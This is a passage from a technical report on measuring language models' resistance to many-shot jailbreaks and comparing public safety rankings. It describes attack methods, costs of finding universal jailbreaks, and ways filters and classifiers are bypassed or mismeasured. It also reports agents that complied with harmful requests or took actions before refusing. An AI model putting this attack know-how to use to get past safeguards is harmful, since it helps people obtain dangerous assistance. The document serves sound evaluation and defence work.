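| Fine-tuning, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* | 48 shots, within 8,192 tokens | Up to 64 examples, and long conversations |
| SafeEnd | 256 shots | Two long-document benchmarks |
| Splitting the input, Chen and colleagues | About 58,000 words | Up to 32,768 words |
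| Activation probes, Kramár and colleagues | About a million tokens | About a million tokens |

The attacks should also use formats and topics that are new to the defence. Otherwise, a defence that only recognises one layout will look like one that stops the model learning from harmful examples. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* gives a reason to vary topics. Its defence adds a fixed set of harmless demonstrations when it detects an attack, and the paper warns that this may work less well when the harmful demonstrations cover many subjects. Developers can tell the evaluator which formats and topics they used, so that the evaluator can write new ones.

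Harmless many-shot tasks show whether the defence has damaged in-context learning. A model that ignored every example in its prompt would resist the attack but could no longer learn from examples how to sort customer complaints. The evaluator should plot accuracy against the number of harmless examples, with and without the defence, and check that the defended model still improves as examples are added.

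Running these tasks at each prompt length also separates the defence's effect from a general decline in performance. In *When Refusals Fail*, agents' performance on both harmless and harmful tasks fell more than 50% by 100,000 tokens, so a defence added at that length could appear to work only because the model had become worse at both.

Evaluators should test for over-refusal at the same prompt lengths as the attacks. The most informative prompts are legitimate ones that look like attacks. A content moderator might paste in 200 labelled abusive messages and ask the model to label another. The prompt is long, repetitive and full of harmful text, but a useful model should answer it. A defence might block many-shot attacks by refusing all such prompts, and ordinary over-refusal tests would miss this because their questions are short.

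Finally, the test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works. *MINE* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection that kept attack success at or below 3.31% in standard long-context tests. When attackers adapted to the defence, their average success rate on Llama-3.1-70B rose to 4.76% in short contexts and 23.20% in long ones. Kramár and colleagues say their improved probes do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and the SafeEnd study leaves stronger tests of this kind to later work. An evaluator can give a separate team a full description of the defence and a fixed number of attempts, then report that team's success rate beside the rate from standard tests.

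## Making results comparable across providers

Suppose one provider reports that many-shot attacks succeed 3% of the time on its model, and another reports 12%. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for treating such a gap as evidence that one system is safer. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

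They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. Nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one, and enrolling more patients wouldn't fix the comparison. Comparing a 3% rate at 64 shots with a 12% rate at 512 shots has the same problem, as does comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-ten rate.

The second condition can fail even when both teams follow the same procedure, just as an intelligence test fails if only some of the children speak its language. In jailbreak tests, the judge is a common cause, because its error rates can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for one attack where the choice of judge changed which of two Claude models looked safer. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT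 gave 64% and 36%.

### A threat model for many-shot tests

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and what the attacker can do. Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the idea to jailbreaks with three parts: a success criterion, a distribution of goals and the conditions of the attack. A rule for combining attempts then turns these into a single rate. For a many-shot test, the parts might look like this:

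| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Which answers count as harmful | Specific, accurate help with a crime |
| Distribution of goals | Which requests the result should apply to | Requests for help with fraud that a novice might make |
| Conditions | The attacker's access and resources | API access, filters on, up to 512 demonstrations from a private stock |
| Combining rule | How attempts become a rate | One answer per request |

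The judge is a proxy for the success criterion, and the test requests are a sample from the distribution of goals. Changing any row changes the quantity being estimated, so two teams that want comparable results should agree on all four rows before running any tests.

A written threat model also determines how to score a language model whose context window is too short for 512 demonstrations. If the threat model allows an attacker to send up to 512, the language model has resisted the longest attacks, since the attacker can't deliver them. If the threat model requires the language model to receive 512, there is no result at that length. Either interpretation is defensible as long as the whole table uses the same one.

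### Context limits and tokenizers

A prompt that fits in one model's context window may not fit in another's of the same size, because their tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, can split it differently. For example, if a demonstration takes 200 tokens on one model, 512 demonstrations take 102,400 tokens and fit in a 128,000-token window, but if each takes 260 tokens on another model, they take 133,120 and don't fit.

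Differences of this size exist even within one company. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words under the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with about 750,000 on earlier models. The same text therefore takes about 35% more tokens, so a 200-token demonstration would become roughly 270 tokens.

The evaluator should send every model the same text and report its length in characters and in each provider's tokens. Trimming the demonstrations until the token counts match would give the models different examples, which is a worse problem than different counts.

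The advertised window can also overstate the room for a prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens but a maximum input of 922,000, which leaves 128,000 for the answer. At 200 tokens per demonstration, the input limit allows 4,610 demonstrations, compared with 5,250 for the full window. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists million-token windows for all four current models, from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Haiku 5.5, and explains how to look up each model's input limit through the API.

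Products handle over-long prompts differently. Anthropic's models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 return an error when the prompt and answer together exceed the context window, instead of silently cutting text, according to the company's guide from the Claude 4.6 period. Chat applications may drop the oldest text. A 512-shot prompt could then reach the model with only its last 300 demonstrations, and the evaluator would plot the result at the wrong shot count. Comparing the input token count in each response with the expected count catches most such cuts. Evaluators should also turn off the automatic summarising of earlier conversation that some APIs offer for long sessions, since it would replace the demonstrations with a summary.

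The main comparison should cover only the range that every model accepts. For example, if a demonstration takes 200 tokens for one model and 260 for another, and both have a 128,000-token window, a grid that doubles the number of shots at each step gives a shared range of 0 to 256 shots. Any average over the curve has to be limited to the shared range too.

A separate test should then fill each model's context window, because the shared range may leave out most of what a long-context model accepts. Kim and colleagues found that two of their models became vulnerable only near the maximum length. A million-token model tested only to 128,000 tokens could have a similar weakness that the test would miss. Full-length results should go in their own column because the models have different limits. Full-length tests are also expensive for some models. At the listed $8 per million input tokens, 100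 prompts of 900,000 tokens cost $720 on Claude Fable 5.2, compared with $9 at the lowest listed price for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Message format, reasoning and probabilities

An evaluator can write the invented dialogue as text inside a single user message, with labels for the two speakers, or submit each invented answer as a real assistant turn, which the provider then marks in its own format. Anthropic's API lets callers supply earlier assistant turns, according to *Count tokens in a Message*. The API joins consecutive turns from the same speaker into one, so if a script leaves out an assistant turn, the prompt loses a demonstration without producing an error.

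Sending the prompt as separate turns to one provider and as a single block of text to another would confound the provider with the format. In the 2024 study, changing only the speaker labels moved the intercept. Plain text inside one message is the safer choice for the main comparison because every chat API accepts it. Where several providers accept invented turns, a second comparison in that format is worth running, since a defence may depend on the markers between turns.

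An API request may carry no system prompt, which is the set of instructions a model receives before the conversation, while a consumer application usually has a long one. An evaluator should use the same short system prompt for every API, or none. To study an application, the evaluator can test it directly or reproduce its system prompt if the provider publishes it, as Anthropic does for Claude.

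Evaluators can no longer standardize reasoning across providers by turning it off. Reasoning is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with it off. The remaining settings have names such as "low" and "high", but "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at two companies. Default settings also differ, even between Anthropic's own models. Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so comparing them at their defaults would vary the effort along with the model.

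The reasoning effort setting can greatly affect results, as the large gap between low and high effort in GPT-oss-120b showed. No single setting is fair to every model, so it is most useful to test each one at its default, which most users get, and at its lowest and highest settings. Reporting the average number of reasoning tokens shows how much the model reasoned at each setting.

When reasoning is on, OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities. An evaluator therefore can't run GPT-6 Astra at the same fixed temperature as an open-weight model or fit the 2024 power law to its results. Comparisons across providers have to use attack success rates, with log-likelihood as an extra measure for the models that allow it.

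### Updates and account restrictions during a test

A model's answers can change even when its ID stays the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind an ID never change, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can, and that these changes occasionally alter behaviour slightly. For some earlier models, the short name is an alias for the most recent dated version, so an evaluator should use the full dated name. OpenAI likewise offers snapshots that lock a model version. Even with the version fixed, a test repeated three months later may run the same weights with a different safety filter.

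If an evaluator tests one provider in March and another in May, changes to the systems around the models can distort the comparison. It is better to send each prompt to every provider before moving to the next prompt. The evaluator can also repeat a small fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of the test. If one provider's results shift by more than chance would explain, the system around its model has probably changed.

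Testing can change how a provider treats the account. OpenAI says that for GPT-5 it sorts requests by risk, returns errors to organisations that repeatedly exceed a threshold, and cuts off access if this continues, usually after seven days. It may also delay an answer while it runs more checks, or permanently block an individual user's identifier. For suspicious cybersecurity traffic on newer models, OpenAI can temporarily suspend access and return a distinct error code.

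An evaluator who increases the shot count from zero to 512 would meet these restrictions mainly at the end, and the falling success rate would look like resistance to long prompts. Randomising the order of the shot counts prevents this bias, though it doesn't recover the lost data. The evaluator should agree the test with the provider in advance and ask whether the agreement changes any of the safeguards. If it does, the results apply to the evaluator's account and may not match what an ordinary customer would get.

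### The bare model and the deployed system

Most commercial models now run behind safeguard filters, which many customers can't turn off. A many-shot test of such a service measures the deployed system, including the filters and any routing between models, rather than the trained model alone.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 many-shot prompts to a deployed system. Filters block 60 of them, and 8 of the other 40 get harmful answers. The system's attack success rate is 8%, because the rate counts all 100 prompts, including the blocked ones.

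Dividing 8 by 40 gives 20%, but that is not the bare model's rate, because the filters determined which 40 prompts got through. Filters that screen prompts may mostly stop blatant requests that the model would have refused anyway, in which case 20% is too high. Filters that screen answers mostly stop harmful ones, in which case 20% is too low. The possible range is wide:

| What the bare model would have done with the 60 blocked prompts | Its rate on all 100 |
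|---|---|
| Given no harmful answers | 8% |
| Given 12 harmful answers, the same share as for the other 40 | 20% |
| Given 30 harmful answers | 38% |
| Given 60 harmful answers | 68% |

Without more information, the evaluator can report only that the bare model's rate on these prompts is between 8% and 68%. Sampling error would widen that range.

Suppose a rival system has no filters and gives harmful answers to 15 of the same 100 prompts. The first system is safer as deployed, at 8% against 15%. Comparing 20% with 15% doesn't show that the first provider's model is weaker, because the two rates come from different sets of prompts. A fairer check uses the rival's results on the same 40 prompts. If it gave harmful answers to four of them, the comparison is 20% against 10%, although 40 prompts are too few to establish a difference of that size. Even with more data, the result would apply only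 to prompts that get past the first provider's filters.

The share of prompts a filter blocks can also change as the shot count rises. Many filters catch less as inputs grow longer, so a system's attack success rate may rise because the filter misses more, the model refuses less, or both. Plotting the blocked share beside the success rate shows whether the filter's behaviour changed, though it can't fully separate the two causes.

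Measuring the bare model requires access without filters. Such access is simple to get for open-weight models and for developers testing their own models. Kim and colleagues could switch off the filters on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Microsoft lets customers configure the filters it adds to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, but these settings don't control safeguards OpenAI may have built in elsewhere. The host is therefore part of the system being tested, and results for the same model on two hosts belong in separate rows.

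Anthropic has released two models that allow a nearly controlled comparison. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model of that name includes safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without those classifiers. An evaluator with access to both could send them identical prompts and estimate how much protection the classifiers add. However, only selected organisations can use Mythos 5, and having the same capabilities doesn't mean the two models refuse equally often apart from the classifiers.

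The rate to report depends on the decision the result will inform. A customer choosing a service needs the system's rate. The bare model's rate matters more to someone asking what would happen if an attacker got past the filter, or if the provider offered the model elsewhere with weaker safeguards. A report that gives only one rate should identify which one in the headline result.

### Logging blocks, errors and truncated answers

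A blocked request can look like a successful attack or a model refusal, depending on the software. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the API returns a normal response with a stop reason of "refusal" and often no text. A judge that searches for apologies would find none in an empty answer and record a successful attack. On Azure, a blocked request returns an error, which a script might discard as a technical fault.

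The stop reason alone doesn't always show whether the model or a classifier declined the request. Anthropic notes that the model's own refusals can carry the same stop reason as classifier blocks. A separate field names the policy area that triggered the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio", but it can be empty. The evaluator should save the raw response and label unclear cases as refusals of unknown origin.

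Evaluation software defaults also affect the count. In Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, a blocked request typically scores zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from failing the task. In a test for harmful output, that zero would make a filter's block look like the model's own resistance. Users can set Inspect to record each refusal as an error instead. One of its standard agents also retries up to three times after a refusal, so a test meant to measure one attempt could include four.

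A response may come from a different model than the one the evaluator chose. Customers of Anthropic's API can have declined requests passed to a less restricted or less capable Claude model, and the response then names the model that replied. After a switch, the API may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. An evaluator who samples the same prompt ten times could therefore get ten answers from the substitute and attribute them to the original model. The API switches models only if the customer requests it, so an evaluator can avoid this problem by leaving the feature off. In the Claude applications, automatic switching is on by default for Anthropic's Fable models.

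A filter may also stop an answer partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, which is sensible for a product, but an attacker who received harmful instructions before the cut-off could still use them. The judge should grade whatever text reached the user.

| Outcome | System's rate | Bare model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses in ordinary text | Not harmful | Not harmful |
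| A filter blocks the request before any text appears | Not harmful | Unknown |
| A filter stops an answer partway | Grade the text received | Harmful if that text is harmful, otherwise unknown |
| A different model answers | Grade the answer | Unknown |
| The model reaches its output limit | Grade the text received | Grade the text received |
| The service is overloaded or fails | Send again | Send again |
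| The provider suspends the account | Missing, reported separately | Missing |
| The prompt exceeds the input limit | Not tested at that length | Not tested at that length |

Reasoning models need a generous output limit because their reasoning can count towards it. A low limit may leave an empty answer that a judge records as harmless. Time limits also need to be generous. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns that extra checks can delay an answer, so a script that times out after 60 seconds would tend to drop the most sensitive requests.

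Missing results belong in the report because they may not be random. If 10 of 100 requests end in errors and 5 of the other 90 get harmful answers, 5.6% of the completed requests got harmful answers. But if the errors all came from one harm category, that figure covers a different mix of requests than the evaluator planned.

### One fixed attack set or equal effort against each model

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker develops on the system under test, from transfer attacks, developed on another system. If an evaluator chooses demonstrations by trying them on model A and then sends the same prompts to model B, the attack is direct for A but a transfer attack for B. A may then look less safe than B only because the evaluator tuned the prompts on A.

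The simplest remedy is a fixed set of prompts built without using any of the models being compared. Every model then receives identical text, so the evaluator can compare outcomes request by request and repeat the test on later models. Outsiders can also check what each model received. These are strong advantages for ranking models or tracking progress.

A fixed set of prompts can still favour one model by accident. In Kim and colleagues' role-play tests at about 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B looked far more resistant than Qwen2.5-7B when the prompt was filled with essays, but far less resistant when it was filled with meaningless prose. With the most effective harmless or meaningless filler for each model, attacks succeeded 95% of the time against Llama and 71% against Qwen, which suggests that both are highly vulnerable.

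This is the main argument for tailoring the attack to each model, as a determined attacker would. A provider could also train against a familiar fixed set and improve its score without making its model much harder to attack. The FAR.AI team partly tailored its staged search. It started with the same 1,500 variants for every model, then chose separately for each model which ones to carry forward.

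Equal effort is hard to define, however. The same budget buys at least 80 times as many input tokens on the cheapest version of Claude Haiku 5.5 as on Claude Fable 5.2. The same number of attempts reveals more about an open-weight model, which provides probabilities that help an attacker, than about a closed model that returns only a block. How much a team achieves in the same working hours depends on its skill and on how well it already knows each model. A low attack success rate after a tailored search may therefore mean that the model is resistant or that the search was poor.

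Evaluators comparing providers should first test every model on the same fixed set of prompts, which should include several kinds of demonstration. They can then run a tailored test, in which they search for the best attack on each model, with the same number of attempts and the same rules for every model. Because the best result of a search is partly luck, they should choose each model's attack on one set of requests and measure its success on another. If both tests rank the models in the same order, the ranking is much more convincing. If the rankings differ, the tailored result is usually the better guide to how a model would withstand a skilled attacker, and the fixed result to how it would withstand someone reusing a known attack. The two results should be reported separately, because an average wouldn't measure resistance to either kind of attacker.

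### Reporting checklist

A report that compares providers should state:

- the success criterion, the kinds of request covered, the attacker's assumed access, and how attempts become a rate
- the full model ID, the host, the test dates, and whether the evaluator used an API or an application
- whether the demonstrations were text in one message or separate turns, and any system prompt
- the prompt length in shots, characters and each provider's tokens, with the shared range marked
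- the reasoning setting, output limit and temperature, or that the provider doesn't allow a choice
- which filters were active, whether the rate describes the system or the bare model, and any special terms for the test account
- the number of blocks, model refusals, harmful answers, substitute answers, errors and untested prompts at each shot count
- the judge's error rates for each model
- which models the evaluator used to develop the attacks, and how much effort went into tailoring them

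## What current public safety rankings measure

Several organisations now rank language models from different providers by how well they resist misuse. One ranking counts the attacks that work reliably, others report the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and another combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. None of these headline numbers shows how attack success changes with shot count, so a model could rank first on all of them and still comply with harmful requests at 512 shots.

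### From refusal tests to attack tests

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, November 2024) tried to standardise safety testing by running 24 prominent models on the same five benchmarks. Before that, developers had mostly chosen their own tests. Only three of the 24 models had a full, current HarmBench result from either their developer or the benchmark's makers. The paper also cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

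Running every model on the same tests made the results easier to compare, but the tests didn't cover long prompts. A later version of HELM Safety sends HarmBench's 400 text requests directly, without the 16 attack methods that Mazeika and colleagues had applied to them. It covers 81 models, and a Stanford database of the results lists the test as saturated, which usually means that most models score too well for the test to distinguish between them.

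Kaiyom and colleagues complained that developers' own safety reports covered a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. The same caution applies to many-shot results in system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests. For example, a 98% refusal rate on "many-shot prompts" would mean little unless the card also gave the shot count and said whether the model was tested with its filters.

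### FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, from July 2026, compares flagship models from four companies through their APIs, with the providers' safeguards in place. Timm and colleagues built its attacks from 67 techniques: 23 that carry the harmful request, 21 add-ons such as a persona, 17 that transform the text or convert it to another medium, and six follow-up messages. A program combined the techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

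The team calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks the team found.

| Model | Random attacks, out of 1,000 | Expert attacks, out of 500 | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
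| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert pool was half the size of the random one, so the raw counts understate how much expertise helped. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any one model, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

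The count of universal jailbreaks is useful for judging whether someone could find one attack and reuse it for many requests, but it excludes any attack with a success rate below 75%. If all 1,500 attacks worked half the time on some model, that model would have no universal jailbreaks, the same score as a model that refused every request. The count would also stay the same if a many-shot attack's success rate rose from 5% at 16 shots to 70% at 512.

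### How judge errors raise the 75% threshold

Three automatic judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it passed all three. To check the judges, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

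The missed answers make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. With those two error rates, an attack that truly succeeded on 90% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 69% and wouldn't count as universal. The true rate would have to be about 98% for the measured rate to reach 75%.

The effect also differs between subject areas. In cyber, the judges missed 11.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged none, so an attack with a true success rate of about 85% would qualify. In biology, they missed 33.3% and again wrongly flagged none, so even an attack that always succeeded would have a measured success rate of only 67%, too low to qualify.

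The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models, possibly in part because of judge error. Judge error doesn't always prevent detection, since the expert's attacks included ten universal biological jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. The judges presumably miss fewer answers when an attack produces long, detailed ones. The estimate of judge error in biology also rests on only 60 harmful answers. Still, the zeros in biology don't prove that safeguards there are stronger than in cyber.

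Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. The evidence supports this for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the judges' miss rates were similar, at 23.0% and 24.7%. The miss rate can't be estimated for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because review found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 labelled answers from those models.

The review probably made the judges look slightly more accurate than they are. The first labellers disagreed with the judges on 84 answers. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judges on 18, which raised overall agreement from 86% to 89%. But they didn't recheck the other 516 answers, some of which the judges and the first labellers may have got wrong in the same way. Rechecking a random sample of the 516 would have tested this.

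The labellers were experienced red-teamers, not specialists in chemistry or biology. They checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, and nobody tested whether the instructions were correct. The results therefore show how often safeguards failed to stop detailed answers, but are weaker evidence of how much those answers would help an attacker.

### What the dollar figures mean

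*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, describes the ranking in terms of what an attacker would have to pay. Each headline cost appears to be the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. If so, the team spent about $3,700 in total on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok's lower cost per jailbreak comes mostly from the larger number of jailbreaks found.

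An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also calculated the expected cost of finding the first. They assumed an attacker who tries each jailbreak on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the rest on about 100 requests in total. They also adjusted for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten versions of the same trick than one of ten different tricks. For Grok 4.5, their estimates range from $102 for chemical weapons to $206 for cyberattacks, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from $307 to $581.

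These estimates depend heavily on the attacker's method. Someone who skipped the eight-request screen would pay about $6,200 instead of $581 for a cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the team varied the assumptions, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of those two models is therefore more reliable than either price. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

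Where the search found no universal attack, the team reports a lower limit of $14,200, based on a standard rule for zero results. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share of universal attacks in that pool is probably no more than about three in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 333 attacks on average to find a universal one.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much if a universal jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong because the limit applies to the average cost. If three in every 1,000 attacks were universal, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost. The limit also covers only attacks drawn at random from this pool. The study left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and these attacks can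 be particularly effective against the most resistant models.

The $14,200 limit is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every subject area, and for the other two models in biology, although the formula includes each model's own price per attempt. It can't be used to rank models that share it. The report's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold also depends on these limits, since the costs for the two models the team did break differ only about fivefold.

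### Demonstrations in the FAR.AI attacks

One of the 21 add-ons is "few-shot priming", which puts demonstrations before the request. The study treats each add-on as either present or absent, so it doesn't show how the success rate changes as the number of demonstrations grows, for example from 8 to 64 to 512. The word "few" also suggests that these prompts are far shorter than those used in many-shot attacks.

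An evaluator could add shot count to this design without rebuilding it, by splitting each attack that includes few-shot priming into several that differ only in the number of examples. The staged search would have to change, however, because plotting a curve of results against shot count requires the low results as well as the high ones.

Longer prompts would also raise the measured cost of an attack, but not by enough to make it impractical. If a report gives only the dollar cost, a reader can't tell whether an attack is expensive because it rarely works or because its prompt is long.

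### Gray Swan's break rates

Gray Swan, a company that also runs red-teaming contests, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. As of early December 2026, the tracker covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks. Two benchmarks measure resistance to attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and each covers 54 models. The score is the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds, so lower is better.

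| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Unlike FAR.AI's count, this score includes attacks that work only occasionally. A model with a 2.9% break rate could easily have no universal jailbreaks, since no single attack has to succeed on most requests to produce that rate. Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI's November models are therefore consistent with FAR.AI finding no universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

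The benchmarks include both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, and the headline scores aren't split by prompt length or number of demonstrations. If some attacks contain many demonstrations, readers can't separate their results from the average. Publishing the typical number of tokens per attack and a separate rate for the longest attacks would show how much the score covers without revealing any prompts.

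Gray Swan gets attacks for its tests from its public contests. If contestants developed some of these attacks against older models that the benchmark also scores, a newer model may look more resistant by comparison than it is. Knowing each model's release date and the date of the attack set would help readers judge how large this advantage could be.

### What 2.8% means in the November contest

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new version offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. In the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

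In the contest, each user message counts as one attempt. If a participant uses nine messages to set up an attack and succeeds with the tenth, the success rate for that conversation is only 10%. A one-line question and a prompt containing 512 demonstrations would each count as one attempt. "Attempt" may mean something different in the benchmark scores, since they include attacks that take several turns.

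The rate also depends on who took part. Only 1,179 participants, about 26%, achieved any break, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. Without the other participants, there would have been fewer attempts and the same number of breaks, so the rate would have been higher with no change in the models. The differences between models are more informative than the overall 2.8%, provided that equally skilled people attacked each one. Gray Swan helps by hiding the models' names during the contests, but participants may still learn which ones are hard to break and spend less time on them.

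Human contestants can adapt to a model's answers, which FAR.AI's attacks did not do. But contestants competing for a prize may prefer short prompts, which let them try more ideas in a day. The contest is therefore good evidence of how models resist persistent, inventive people, but probably a poor substitute for testing them with a planned series of long prompts.

### Arena's repeated runs

Arena, an evaluation company that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, published its first ranking of agent safety on 3 December 2026. It is separate from Gray Swan, whose contest platform is also called Arena. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 harmful requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real user conversations with AI systems. It tested each of 15 open-weight models five times on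 every request, running them as agents with tools in a sandbox cut off from the internet.

On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs and complied at least once in five runs for 28.8% of requests. Inkling 2 Small had the lowest rate per run, at 3.6%, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest, at 44.2%.

Attempts on MiniMax M3.1 Flash succeeded 44.2% of the time, and 68.3% of requests succeeded at least once in five independent runs. If every request had the same 44.2% chance of success, that second figure would be about 95%. The failures were therefore spread unevenly, with the model complying repeatedly with some requests and refusing others every time, which can't be seen from Gray Swan's per-attempt rates alone.

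The test also exposed a kind of failure that a chat test would miss. When a model used a tool first, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it replied in words first. In 29.5% of cases, a model that eventually refused had already taken an action. A judge that read only the final message would have recorded these as clean refusals.

Arena describes the ranking as a preview and plans to test closed models later. No person pressed the models after a refusal, and the reported rates aren't split by prompt length. The ranking therefore shows how often these agents comply with harmful requests and how much repetition increases compliance, but not how added demonstrations would change the result.

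### Artificial Analysis and the cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on FAR.AI's count, Gray Swan's break rates and Arena's compliance rates. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, therefore also gives credit for answering harmless requests. The index covers 56 models and draws on five tests. Four are public, and the fifth, which the company developed, checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

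For each type of harm, the index includes harmful requests and harmless counterparts. Its score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out areas such as bias, where people disagree about the right answer.

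A combined score can hide differences in how often models refuse harmful requests, which is what a many-shot evaluator wants to see. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted for two-thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for the rest. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3. A model that refused 90% and answered 88% would get the same score, although it failed to refuse ten times as many harmful requests.

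The same averaging would dilute a weakness to long prompts. If attacks made up a fifth of an index, and many-shot prompts made up a tenth of those attacks, a model that failed every many-shot prompt would lose only two points out of 100. An evaluator may therefore learn almost nothing about many-shot attacks from the total, even if the index includes a many-shot test, so the separate result for each technique is more useful.

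Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This difference is reasonable given its aim of reproducing what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But the ranking therefore compares deployed systems with bare models, so filters may account for some or all of a closed model's lead.

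### Cisco's proposal for paired results

Cisco's 2026 report on 15 models notes that common safety benchmarks are designed to test a single turn. It proposes that developers publish attack success rates for paired test conditions, with a separate rate for each family of attacks. It also recommends a manual review of any model whose rates under the two conditions differ by more than 15 percentage points, a gap that a single average would hide.

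The Cisco leaderboard groups its multi-turn attacks into five strategies, including role-play and gradual escalation, but none is a many-shot attack. The proposal would be easy to adapt by pairing the zero-shot rate with the rate at a fixed higher count, such as 256 shots. This would add only one long condition to the test, though two points can't replace a full curve.

A 15-point limit would be too high for the most serious harms. A model whose rate rose from 0% to 12% on requests about biological weapons would pass without review, while one whose rate rose from 20% to 36% on requests for insults would be reviewed. The limit should depend on the type of harm.

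### Why the ranks cannot be merged

Averaging a model's positions across several rankings would be misleading, because the rankings measure different quantities and often cover different models. FAR.AI's main comparison covers models available in July 2026, Gray Swan's newest scores are for models from November, and Arena's first ranking covers only open-weight models.

| Source | What it tested | What the number estimates | Information on long prompts |
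|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | Closed models with safeguards, through APIs | Number of attacks that succeed on at least 75% of requests in one area, and the cost of finding one | Demonstrations present or absent, no curve |
| Gray Swan, benchmarks | 54 models on chemical and biological misuse | Chance of a break within one attempt | Headline rates not split by length |
| Gray Swan, November contest | Models with hidden names | Breaks per user message by the people who took part | Headline rates not split by length |
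| 凤凰网科技, on Arena's ranking | 15 open-weight models as agents | Share of runs that comply, and share of requests that succeed within five runs | Reported rates not split by length |
| Artificial Analysis | Closed models as served, open-weight models without filters | Weighted average of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | One combined score, no curve |
| Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024 | 24 models on five benchmarks | Scores on standard safety tests | No series of shot counts |

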